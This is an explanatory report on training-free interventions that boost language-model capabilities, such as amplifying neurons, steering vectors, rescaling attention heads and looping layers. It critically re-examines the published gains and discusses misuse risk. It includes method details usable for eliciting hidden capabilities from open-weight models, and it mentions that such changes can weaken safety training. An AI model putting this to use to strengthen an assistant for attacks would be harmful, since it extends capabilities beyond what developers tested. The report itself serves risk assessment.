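# Training-free changes inside AI models that raise their capabilities: misuse risk and the role of interpretability

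## How a model can be improved without retraining, and why that might be a risk

A training-free internal intervention changes an AI model's computation while the model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, it might double the output of a few chosen parts, add a fixed list of numbers to the model's intermediate results, or run some of the model's layers twice. Researchers report that such changes raise scores on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, in many cases by a few percentage points or less.

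People already have other ways to get better results from a trained model. They can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task), word the request better, or ask for many answers and keep the most common one. *Summarize Before You Speak with ARACH* (2026), which proposes an internal change, describes prompting and repeated sampling as treating the model as a black box, since they only change the input or select from the outputs. An internal change alters the computation between input and output, so a user could in principle combine it with either method.

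The idea draws heavily on interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. To learn what a part does, researchers often switch it off or turn it up and watch the output. Leaving the same change in place is a way to control the model. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the two uses are mechanically similar but have different aims. They want the field to do more of the second, improving models "from the inside" as well as by adding data and computing power. Because much interpretability research is motivated by safety, using it this way raises an awkward question about misuse.

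### One pass through a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, it makes one pass over the tokens so far and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate. Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as using the standard version, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

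The forward pass begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This list is the starting value of a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer (GPT-3 has 96) computes something from the sum and adds the result back in. What an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

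A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. If the text so far is "The capital of France is", a head working at the last word can fetch what earlier layers have stored at "France". The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately, and its units are neurons. Every neuron computes a single number from the running sum, its activation, and then adds a fixed list of numbers of its own to the sum, in proportion to that activation. GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has 24 layers with 4,096 of these neurons in each. If *x* stands for the running sum when it reaches a layer, the layer does this:

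*x′* = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x″* = *x′* + feedforward(*x′*)

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the running sum into the scores, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because every part contributes by addition, the final score of any token is itself a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original lookup. Real models also rescale the running sum at several points, so this breakdown is exact only if the rescaling is held fixed. The breakdown lets researchers ask how much of an answer's score came from one particular head, and what would happen if that head contributed more.

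### Three operations

The simplest intervention is scaling, which multiplies a component's output *h* by a factor *g*. A factor of zero removes the component, a factor between zero and one weakens it, and a factor above one amplifies it. *Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora, 2026) scaled neurons in GPT-2, mostly by factors between 1.5 and 3. It used a hook, a short piece of code that intercepts and changes values during the model's forward pass. Removing the hook restores the original model exactly.

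The second operation adds a steering vector *v* to *h*, which becomes *h* + *a* × *v*, where *a* sets the strength. The most common way to compute *v* uses two sets of texts, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows its opposite or its absence. The researcher records the activations at some layer for both sets, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and found that as they raised *a*, the target trait grew stronger at first and then faded, while the text became less and less coherent.

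A third kind of change alters the order or number of layers without changing the components themselves. A model with six layers might run them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6. This is possible because every layer reads from and adds to the same running sum, so the output of layer 4 has the right form to go back into layer 3. But repeating layers can make a model worse. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tested running blocks of layers three times in a small Gemma model, with every possible start and end, and every version did worse than the unmodified model. The paper attributes this to the repeated layers receiving a running sum unlike any they received in training. Blending the repeated result with earlier values keeps the sum closer to what the layers normally receive, and *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues,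 2026) reports gains of up to 2.64 points when this is done.

All of these methods need access to the model's internals while it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. Customers who use a closed model over the internet normally only exchange text with it, and cannot read or change the activations unless the company offers a way. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zhang and colleagues rate both scaling and vector addition as needing little compute, unlike methods that update the weights. Repeating layers takes somewhat more. Running four layers of a 28-layer model a second time adds about 14% to the layers' computation.

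The next step is to choose which parts of the model to change. GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 feed-forward neurons, and amplifying the wrong ones either achieves nothing or makes the model worse. Akhtar and colleagues ran the model on task examples and on neutral text, then picked the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. Zhang and colleagues describe such comparisons as quick but only correlational, because a neuron can be active during arithmetic without helping with it. Tests that disturb a component and measure the effect give better evidence but are slower. Another option is to test every candidate without explaining what each one does. Lys and colleagues chose their layers in roughly this way, scoring all the candidate blocks on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, and keeping the best.

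The last requirement is a stock of questions with known answers, because the layer, the strength and the number of neurons all need tuning. Akhtar and colleagues tried 2,016 settings for each task, and a search through even hundreds will find a few that score well by luck. Careful researchers therefore hold some questions back for a final test. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from 160 competition mathematics problems, used another 60 to choose the layer and strength, and then scored the result once on 280 new ones. Across three models of eight or nine billion weights, the best internal method gained between 0.71 and 3.22 percentage points, or two to nine extra problems out of 280. The gains also didn't carry over reliably to other competitions. On Qwen3-8B, all five internal methods improved the score on these problems, but none improved it on AMC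 2023. Three of them more than doubled the score on AIME 2024, though that set is so small that a single problem moves the score by more than three points.

### Eliciting an ability and creating one

A small calculation shows where the gains can come from. Suppose that only two answers to a question matter, and that the right one scores 2.0 and the wrong one 2.5. Softmax then gives the right answer a probability of *e*^2.0 / (*e*^2.0 + *e*^2.5), or about 38%. Suppose also that one attention head supplies 0.6 of the right answer's 2.0 and nothing to the wrong answer. Double that head's output and it supplies 1.2. The right answer now scores 2.6 against 2.5, and its probability is about 52%. Nobody has taught the model anything, yet its preferred answer has changed from wrong to right. (Any factor above about 1.83 would have been enough.)

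If the head had contributed nothing, doubling it would have left the probability at 38%. Doubling a head that contributed 0.6 to both answers would also have left it there, because the scores would rise to 2.6 and 3.1 and the gap between them would stay the same. The gain therefore depended on someone finding a component that already favoured the right answer. Real models are more complicated, because changing one head also changes the input to every later layer, so a head that adds nothing to the answer directly may still affect it through those layers.

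Eliciting an ability means getting a model to show one that it has but does not show by default, whereas creating an ability would give the model one that training did not. If the relevant representation does not exist, scaling cannot recover it. Akhtar and colleagues accept this limit, which is almost a matter of arithmetic.

Steering vectors are a harder case, because the added numbers come from outside the pass. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) works from the assumption that a vector can only amplify features the network already contains. In its experiments, vectors roughly matched the accuracy of full retraining for nearly every combination of model and dataset. The vectors were trained, so the result is not training-free, and it is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it. A real test would need a task that the model plainly cannot do by any means,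 and a vector that fails on it.

Bas and Novak's steering vectors did slightly better than a prompt at giving Llama a personality trait (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100, as judged by another model) but far worse at making it impersonate public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They conclude that steering shifts a model's dispositions but does not add knowledge. However, the prompt worked on the same model, so much of what the model needed for the impersonations was already in its weights, and the vector failed to bring it out. Their results are mostly evidence against the idea that one vector at one layer can elicit everything a model knows and can do.

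Repeating layers makes the distinction even less clear. The weights don't change, but the model carries out steps it otherwise wouldn't, so in principle it could solve a problem that needs more sequential steps than it has layers. Gains of two or three points are not evidence that this happens. Lys and colleagues did check that the extra steps contribute something. When they replaced the loop's contribution with random noise of the same size, the model scored lower than with the real loops, and often lower than the unmodified model.

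### The harms, and what to ask of each experiment

One possible direct harm is that a malicious user downloads an open-weight model, applies one of these changes, and gets a stronger assistant for writing malicious software or planning an attack than the developer released. If the change only elicits capabilities the model already has, training still limits what the model can do, but the developer may have tested it performing well below that limit. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk, meaning the additional harm the same person could do compared with using a better prompt, some fine-tuning or a larger model.

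Even if no one has bad intentions, a cheap method that improves every model does harm by speeding up AI progress for everyone, which leaves less time for safety work to keep pace. Researchers call this a capability externality when the method comes out of research done for another purpose, such as safety. Bas and Novak warn that internal changes can also weaken a model's safety training.

How far an experiment supports these worries depends partly on the size of the gain, which can look large or small depending on the unit and the comparison. A right answer whose probability rises from 2% to 3.4% has become 70% more likely, but the model will still almost never give it. An internal change may also beat the untouched model but do worse than a plain instruction. Cai and colleagues found this with Llama on the mathematics problems, where prompting reached 52.14% and the best internal method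 51.79%.

The risk also depends on how much access and skill a method requires. Most people who would misuse a method couldn't use one that needs the model's weights, a labelled set of problems and a week of an expert's time, and those who could would probably be able to fine-tune the model instead. But the skill required can fall quickly once someone turns a method into an easy-to-use tool. For example, Akhtar and colleagues host a web page where visitors can amplify neurons in five small models without writing any code.

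Whether interpretability was responsible for a gain depends on how the researcher found the right component. They may have understood what it computes, made a rough statistical comparison, or tried every option and kept the best. Withholding interpretability findings would clearly have held back the gain only in the first case. Published experiments often fall between these cases. Lys and colleagues took the idea of looping layers from interpretability research, which suggested that successive layers refine a shared draft of the answer, but they found which layers to loop by brute-force search. Akhtar and colleagues identify which neurons to amplify but leave open what those neurons compute.

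## Strengthening chosen neurons and attention heads

### Amplifying neurons in GPT-2

Selective Neuron Amplification, the method that Akhtar and colleagues tried on GPT-2, is about as simple as an internal intervention can be: find the neurons that are more active on one kind of text, then multiply their output. The test covered twelve tasks, drawn from four subjects (arithmetic, poetry, code completion and logic) at three levels of difficulty. One of the arithmetic prompts is "What is 847+293?" For every task the researchers tried all 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium, seven group sizes from 3 to 25 neurons, and twelve multipliers from 1.1 to 2.4. That gives 24 × 7 × 12 = 2,016 settings per task and 24,192 runs in all. (The paper also names GPT-2 Small as a test model, but that model has only 12 layers, and the runs on GPT-2 Medium already account for the whole total.)

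They didn't count right answers on these tasks. They recorded the probability of the correct next token before the change, *P*₀, and after it, *P*₁, and reported the relative gain:

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) / *P*₀ × 100%

All three arithmetic levels and the two harder poetry levels started with a probability below 0.07. These five tasks had a mean gain of 27.85%, and the best setting reached 70.3%. The other seven tasks started above 0.10 and gained less than 8%. The rank correlation between starting probability and gain was −0.762, where −1 would mean that a task with a lower start always gained more. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a user should measure the model's confidence first and amplify only where it is low.

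These gains are much smaller in percentage points. The arithmetic tasks started between 0.003 and 0.026, and a 27.85% gain raises 0.026 to 0.033, an increase of less than one point. Even the record gain of 70.3% would raise a starting score of 0.07 to only 0.12. The code tasks started between 0.32 and 0.51 and gained 3.2% on average, or between 1.0 and 1.6 points. Code therefore probably gained more than arithmetic in absolute terms, though its relative gain was smaller.

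Part of the pattern also comes from dividing each gain by the starting probability. Suppose amplification always multiplied the odds of the right token (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by 1.29. A token that started at 0.026 would rise to 0.033, a relative gain of 28%. One that started at 0.51 would rise to 0.573, a larger absolute gain but a relative gain of only 12%. The code tasks gained less than that, so confidence probably also matters for some other reason.

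It is harder to tell from twelve tasks whether the starting score matters more than the subject, as the paper claims. All the arithmetic tasks started low and all the code and logic tasks started high, so poetry is the only subject with both low and high starting scores. No task started between 0.07 and 0.10. The ordinary correlation, which uses the actual values and not just their order, was −0.503 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

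It is also unclear what the amplification strengthened. Akhtar and colleagues argue that the arithmetic gains are too consistent to be an accident, and that GPT-2 must contain arithmetic circuits (groups of parts that carry out a computation together) that contribute too weakly. But a neuron that responds to digits would also be more active on arithmetic than on neutral text. Amplifying it might make every number more likely, including the right one, without helping the model calculate. Comparing the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of wrong numbers of similar size would separate the two explanations, which the right answer's probability alone can't do.

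Pythia-160M, another small research model, produced the largest relative figure in the paper, a mean gain of 178.98% on arithmetic. The right token's starting probability ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032. A gain of that size would raise the highest of these to about 0.009 (0.0032 × 2.79). If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, it would then give the right one about once in 112 tries instead of once in 312, but if it always picks its most likely token, it will almost certainly still be wrong. Akhtar and colleagues call the Pythia results preliminary.

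The researchers also tested for side effects. A setting that helped arithmetic (15 neurons in layer 8, multiplied by 2.5) reduced fluency in poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, while amplifying the poetry neurons in layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic. Their explanation is that a change in layer 8 passes through every later layer, whereas the model has finished its arithmetic by layer 21. This is plausible, but the size of the loss is difficult to interpret. On two of the three poetry tasks, the model gave the correct token a probability below 7%, so neither could have fallen by 8 points. The figure must come from the easy task alone or from another measure of fluency that the paper doesn't define.

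A loss like this would matter to a company that serves many kinds of request with one modified model. It would matter much less to someone who wants help with a single task, because they can remove the change afterwards.

### The sentiment test

In one further experiment Akhtar and colleagues did count right answers, and the result looks far more impressive. They gave GPT-2 Medium 200 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, and checked which of the two words the model found more likely. The unmodified model got 64% right. They then sorted the sentences by how clearly it preferred one word:

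margin = |*P*(positive) − *P*(negative)| / (*P*(positive) + *P*(negative))

The model had been right on 23 of the 66 sentences with a margin below 0.30 (34.8%). The best setting raised this to 62, a gain of 59.1 percentage points. Results for the 45 sentences with a margin above 0.60 didn't change under any setting. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 57.3 points, which doesn't correspond to any whole number of sentences out of 66.

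There are two reasons to doubt this result. The modified model scored 94% on the sentences it had been least sure about, but 84.4% on those it had been most sure about. The 34.8% score is also below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two words, which suggests that the model was leaning towards the wrong word on these sentences. Reversing all its answers would alone have raised the score to 65%.

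The researchers used the true labels to choose the neurons. They first compared review sentences with neutral text, but this failed because about half of the neurons picked out for positive sentiment were also picked out for negative sentiment. They then compared positive sentences directly with negative ones and found ten neurons for each side in layer 21. Using labels this way is ordinary practice if the final score comes from different sentences. However, the paper describes one set of 200 sentences and mentions no separate ones for finding the neurons or for choosing the layer and multiplier, so the researchers seem to have tuned and scored on the same sentences. Searching 5 layers and 4 multipliers is unlikely to produce 39 extra right answers by luck, but picking 20 neurons out of 4,096 to fit a small sample could contribute a good deal to that gain.

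A more serious doubt is that the paper doesn't specify which ten neurons the researchers amplified for each sentence. If they amplified both the positive and negative groups every time, the sentence determined which group had more effect, and the method is a real classifier. If they amplified the positive group for sentences they knew to be positive, and the negative group for the rest, they gave the model the answer. A large enough multiplier would then push almost any borderline sentence to the correct side. The multipliers in this test went up to about 12, far above the 2 or 3 used elsewhere. Accuracy stayed flat at first, rose steeply and then levelled off, which would fit either procedure. Until someone repeats the test on new sentences, using the same rule to choose neurons for all of them, the 59.1 points are weak evidence of a gain in ability.

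### Rescaling attention heads in models that read images

*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (Lu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) uses more recent models and standard benchmarks. The three models, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision, take images as well as text and write out their reasoning before they answer. The aim was to reduce hallucinations, meaning claims that conflict with the image or with the model's own earlier steps. In one example, the image shows a famous Cold War speech, altered so that it calls on Brezhnev instead of Gorbachev to tear down the wall. When asked whether the text addresses Gorbachev, the unmodified model answers yes, while the modified one answers no, based on the name in the image.

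The method depends on where each head looks. When a head works at some position in the text, it gives every token it can see a weight, and the weights add up to one. The model handles an image as a series of tokens too, so the share of a head's weight that falls on image tokens is easy to compute. In Ocean-R1, a head counts as a perception head if it lies no deeper than layer 7 and gives the image at least 22% of its attention. It counts as a reasoning head if it lies at layer 3 or deeper and gives the image at most 1%. The researchers leave all other heads alone. With *O*₁ to *O*_H as the outputs of the heads in a layer and *W* as the matrix that combines them, the modified layer computes

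*Y* = [*g*₁*O*₁, *g*₂*O*₂, …, *g*_H*O*_H] *W*

where *g* is 1.16 for perception heads, 1.30 for reasoning heads and 1 for the rest. The other two models have slightly different thresholds and factors, up to 1.40.

The image share is a reasonable way to find heads that process the picture, but a crude way to find heads that reason, because a low share shows only that a head attends little to the picture. Heads that copy names or track punctuation would also have a low share.

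Accuracy rose for every model on all five benchmarks, by 0.17 to 6.75 percentage points. The average gain was 4.2 points, from about 54.4% to 58.6%. Ocean-R1 gained the most (5.4 points on average) and R1-Onevision the least (2.2). The method also adds little running time. On HallusionBench, a test of optical illusions and altered images, the average time per batch rose from 101 to 103 seconds, while the competing methods took 1.2 to 6.6 times as long as the unmodified model.

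The true gain is probably somewhat smaller than 4.2 points. Lu and colleagues tried more than 150 combinations of layer boundaries and adopted those that scored well on three datasets. Two of these datasets, SEED-Bench and MathVision, are also among the five benchmarks used to measure the gain. It is hard to estimate how much this overlap inflates the result. Each model uses one setting for all five benchmarks, so luck can inflate the gain less than if each benchmark had its own setting. But the choice of boundaries clearly matters, because Lu and colleagues report a 27.4% gap between the best and the worst.

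In the ablations, the researchers amplified only one of the two groups, and the results fit the labels loosely at best. If the labels were right, amplifying the reasoning heads should help most with mathematics, and amplifying the perception heads should help most with images. On MathVision, amplifying the reasoning heads alone raised Kimi-VL's score by 6.6 points, more than amplifying both groups did, but lowered R1-Onevision's by 3.9. On HallusionBench, amplifying the perception heads alone lowered Ocean-R1's score by 1.3 points, while amplifying the reasoning heads alone raised it by 5.0. Lu and colleagues interpret the exceptions as a sign that perception and reasoning interact. Another possible explanation is that the two groups don't correspond very closely to perception and reasoning.

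Neither ablation amplifies the same number of heads picked at random, which would be an obvious way to check whether a head's share of attention on the image is the right basis for choosing it. The paper cites earlier work in which removing heads that attend strongly to images did more damage than removing random ones, but a head that a model can't do without isn't necessarily one that helps more when amplified. The paper also reports that results were best with roughly 6% of heads selected and got worse as that figure grew towards 18%. This is some evidence that the choice of heads matters, but it doesn't show that image share is the right basis for choosing, since amplifying three times as many heads is a bigger disturbance whichever heads they are.

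Lu and colleagues examined 200 hallucinations by hand to find their causes. They attributed about 16% to perception, 20% to reasoning and 10% to both. More than half had some other explanation.

### Changing where heads look

A head's output depends on which tokens it attends to, so researchers can also intervene one step earlier, on the attention weights themselves. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroTuning*, change the weight on a single token, the first. In many models this is a marker with no content of its own, yet heads give it a large share of their attention. Interpretability researchers call such a token an attention sink, and one explanation is that it gives a head somewhere harmless to put attention it doesn't need. If *a*₀ is the weight on the first token and *a*ᵢ the weight on any other, the method multiplies *a*₀ by a factor γ and rescales everything so that the total is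 still one:

*a*₀′ = γ*a*₀ / *D*, *a*ᵢ′ = *a*ᵢ / *D*, with *D* = (γ − 1)*a*₀ + 1

If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token, 0.3 to one word and 0.1 to another, then with γ = 0.5, *D* is 0.7 and the weights become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. One word still gets three times as much attention as the other, but the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.29, so the head distinguishes more sharply between them. A factor above one flattens the differences. Sentiment classification improved with a higher factor, while BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and logic questions improved with a lower one, so a user would have to change the factor from task to task.

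To decide which heads to change, Han and colleagues scaled the first token's attention weight in one head at a time and checked whether accuracy on labelled validation questions rose or fell. This sorted the heads into two groups, and they applied a single scaling factor to the larger one. The idea of intervening on the first token came from interpretability research, but the procedure doesn't require knowing what any head does. The search takes four to five minutes on one GPU, and the change is four lines of code.

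The headline gains for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.9% on seven classification datasets and 4.5% on seven multiple-choice datasets, are relative. Its average accuracy rose from about 59.6% to 71.4% on the classification datasets, or about 12 percentage points, and from 58.8% to 61.5% on the multiple-choice datasets, or 2.6 points. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it rose from 67.4% to 68.8%.

Some of the classification gains seem to come from fixing the format of the answers. One dataset, SUBJ, asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. The unmodified Qwen-2-7B scored 13% on it, far below chance, which suggests that most of its replies weren't valid labels. Rescaling the first token raised the score to 54.4%. Han and colleagues list format problems among the errors that the method corrects. They also found that it fixes mistakes the model was unsure about but can't override those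 it made with high confidence, roughly as Akhtar and colleagues reported for neurons.

The comparison with fine-tuning bears most directly on misuse. Han and colleagues tested fine-tuning and rescaling the first token on BoolQ, giving each method the same 500 labelled examples. Llama scored 69.6% before either change. It scored 81.2% with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, 82.4% with the first token rescaled, and 83.6% with both. So someone who could already fine-tune the model would have gained 2.4 points by adding the internal change. The fine-tuning was small-scale, and they note that a stronger version might make the same adjustment by itself.

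The paper also describes a version that needs no labels. It searches for the factor that makes the model's next-token predictions least spread out, on the theory that a more certain model is more often right. On five datasets, it performed almost as well as the labelled version. This removes one practical obstacle to misuse, the need for a set of questions with known answers. The method is limited because a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer.

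Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, relied more on an explanation of what heads do. They studied models solving logic puzzles with a prompt that labels every rule ("Rule8", for example) and shows the model how to cite the labels in its proof. From the attention weights, they identified anchor heads, which attend mainly to the current token, and copy heads, which carry a stretch of text from one place to another. A label often appears far from its rule, so the model can fail to recover what the rule says. Their method, Attention-Aware Intervention, strengthens the link from each label to its own rule in these heads and blocks the label's links to other rules, but only while the model processes the prompt.

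Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-32B's score on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles that need five steps of deduction, rose from 79.67% to 82.50%, which is 17 more puzzles out of 600. The gain on a set of ordering puzzles was 1.67 percentage points, or 5 puzzles out of 300. Microsoft's Phi-4 showed no change on ProofWriter and lost 0.4 points on another set. The largest gain in the main results was 4.41 points on a set of 204 puzzles, using a shorter version of the prompt.

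Changing the wording of the prompt made a much bigger difference and requires no access to the model's internals. On the ordering puzzles, the unmodified Qwen3-32B scored 74.67% with the shorter prompt and 88.00% with the longer one.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much the selection of heads matters. When they applied the same change to every head, the two models with 32 billion weights still did better than their unmodified versions. Changing only the anchor and copy heads, which make up between 7% and 20% of the total, gave more consistent improvements across models. The gains therefore seem to have come from the information about which label belongs to which rule, which the researchers supplied from the structure of the prompt. Knowing the heads' roles mostly made the gains more reliable.

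### One repaired error

Interpretability did identify a cause of the decimal error in Llama-3.1-8B, though only for a single question. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied why the model answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. It makes this mistake when the question is in a question-and-answer format, but answers correctly in a plainer one. When Sandoval replaced layer 10's attention output in a failing run with the output recorded from a correct run, the model gave the right answer. The reverse swap produced the error. Unlike the earlier experiments, this method replaces a layer's attention output with one from another run instead of amplifying it.

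The paper reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely token, so repeating the question should give the same answer, and the 1,000 trials amount to about one observation. Sandoval also tried five pairs of decimals. The error appeared in two of them, and the transplant fixed it in one of those.

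The more surprising claim is that any eight of the layer's sixteen even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, while seven are too few and odd-numbered heads never work. This needs independent confirmation, because transformers are not designed to treat even and odd heads differently and the numbering is largely a matter of convention. The paper's introduction also contradicts the claim, saying that the repair needs all 32 heads.

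NYU Tandon's short summary, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, credits the work with a 60% improvement in accuracy, but in the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace before the repair worked. The work showed no general accuracy gain. The repair also has no obvious use, because it needs a run in which the model already answers correctly, and anyone who has such a run could keep using the layout that produced it.

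### The gains in both units

Some papers report their results as relative changes and others as absolute changes. Relative changes look larger, so the table gives each main result both ways.

| Method and test | Gain as reported | In the other unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron amplification, five low-confidence tasks | 27.85% relative, in the probability of one token | Under 2 points |
| Neuron amplification, 66 uncertain sentences | 59.1 points | 170% relative |
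| Head rescaling, three models and five benchmarks | 4.2 points | 7.7% relative |
| ZeroTuning, classification with Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9% relative | About 12 points |
| ZeroTuning, multiple choice with Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% relative | 2.6 points |
| Attention-Aware Intervention, ProofWriter with Qwen3-32B | 2.83 points | 3.6% relative |

Apart from the sentiment test, the double-digit point gain comes from classification tasks where the unmodified model did badly for its size. On harder questions, the gains are about 2 to 5 points. A competent programmer could apply the published versions with little knowledge of interpretability.

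None of these papers tested a leading model of 2026. The largest models they changed were Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 32B, and the rest had 16 billion weights or fewer, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold in much larger models. Within the Qwen3 family, Nguyen and colleagues found that the improvement on ProofWriter and the ordering puzzles grew with model size, up to 32 billion weights. On ProntoQA, another set of logic puzzles, the largest model already scored 99.2% without any change, and the method added one correct answer out of 500.

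## Steering a base model to reason like a thinking model

Steering can produce much larger gains than amplifying neurons or attention heads when there is a better model to copy. A base model has had only its initial training on text. Developers train it further to make a thinking model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, checks its steps and drops approaches that fail. Thinking models do far better at mathematics than base models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of this improvement steering vectors can produce in a base model without changing its weights. If they can produce most of it, a developer who releases a base model has released more ability than its test scores suggest.

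### Building the hybrid model

The researchers began by sorting what thinking models write into kinds of reasoning. They had each thinking model answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many subjects, which produced about 430,000 sentences of reasoning. For each sentence they averaged the activations at one layer over all its tokens, giving a single list of numbers *x*. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes every *x* with a few recurring patterns called features:

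*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_enc))

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Here *z* has one number for each feature, and TopK keeps the three largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to make the reconstruction *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Interpretability researchers usually give these networks a very large number of features. The networks in the final experiments had only 5 to 15, so each feature had to cover a broad type of sentence.

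Another language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) named each feature by reading 100 sentences that activated it strongly and 100 random ones from the same group, then writing a title and description. One feature was titled "Verifying Intermediate Steps", with the example "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?" The categories seem reasonably reliable. A person who labelled 15 of them without seeing the titles agreed fully on eight, partly on six and not at all on one. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, two runs shared 93% of their features on average, compared with about 30% for large autoencoders.

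The features describe the thinking model, so the researchers still needed a vector that would produce each behaviour in the base model. They fed the thinking model's reasoning through the base model and marked every position where the two would have chosen different next tokens. The strongest feature at that position gave it a category *c*. They then fitted one vector *v*_c for each category, and a small network that sets the strength *a*, to minimise

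loss = −log *P*_base(*t* | *h* + *a* × *v*_c)

where *t* is the thinking model's next token and *h* is the base model's activation a little over a third of the way through its layers. The loss falls as the vector makes the base model more likely to write what the thinking model would have written.

In the hybrid, both models process the text at every token. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they don't, the autoencoder acts as a classifier and identifies the strongest category in the thinking model's activations. The program then adds that category's vector to the base model, which writes the token.

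One test problem is to find the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| if |*ax*² + *bx* + *c*| ≤ 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The hybrid made an estimate, checked it, found it too low, and tried specific values until it reached the right answer, 17.

### How much of the gap it recovers

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the share of the difference between base and thinking model that the hybrid makes up:

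gap recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base) × 100%

For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B is a thinking model made from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model scored 69.5%, the thinking model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%. The hybrid closed 26.0 points of the 27.7-point gap, or about 94% (the paper gives 93.6%, presumably from unrounded scores). On MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, the base model scored 61.1%, the thinking model 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%, which closed about 60% of the gap.

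The paper covers nine pairs of models and three benchmarks, the third being 1,000 more problems from the same collection as MATH500. Four of the thinking models come from reinforcement learning alone, which reinforces a model's attempts that reach the right answer. Their hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average, or about 16 percentage points. Another four come from distillation, meaning they learned to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Their hybrids gained about 2.4 points, and the two smallest gained nothing overall.

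The ninth thinking model, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training, and its hybrid recovered about 20%. The paper's 11% average for distilled models seems to include QwQ, because the four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%. An earlier abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* apparently grouped QwQ with the models trained by reinforcement learning. The difference between the two groups is large whichever group includes QwQ.

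Recovery also varied widely around the 76% average. The smallest pair, with half a billion weights, recovered 95% on MATH500 and slightly more than 100% on the additional problems. For the pairs with 7 and 32 billion weights, recovery on these two harder benchmarks averaged about 52%. Steering is therefore least complete for the more capable models on the more difficult problems, where it would matter most.

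In the first public version of the work, a preprint from October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported recovering up to 91% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500 while steering 12% of tokens. The preprint's steering statistics cover five pairs, the four distilled ones and QwQ. In the 2026 version, none of these five recovers more than 31.8% on any benchmark. The pair based on Llama-3.1-8B recovered 36.8% on GSM8K in the preprint, even before the full search for good settings, but −3.4% in 2026, so steering made it slightly worse.

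The researchers chose the steering strength from a fixed set of values in the preprint but used a small trained network to set it in the 2026 version. The scores of the unmodified models also changed. Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.8% on GSM8K in the preprint and 77.3% in 2026, while its thinking counterpart went from 94.2% to 97.2%. These are the same models, so the changes must come from differences in prompting, sampling or grading. They greatly affect gap recovery, because one extra point closes 29% of a 3.4-point gap but only 5% of a 19.9-point gap. The 2026 figures are the better guide, since they cover more model pairs and an extra benchmark, and the researchers checked the grader against human judgments. However, a low base score leaves more room for gains that have little to do with reasoning, and it is unclear how much of the 76% recovery a better prompt would have achieved.

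The control experiments show that the gain depends on which vectors are added and where. With the full method, the pairs with 1.5 and 32 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning each recovered about 77% of the performance gap, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the models perform worse than they did without steering. Steering at random positions also made the smaller model worse, while the larger one still recovered 28%.

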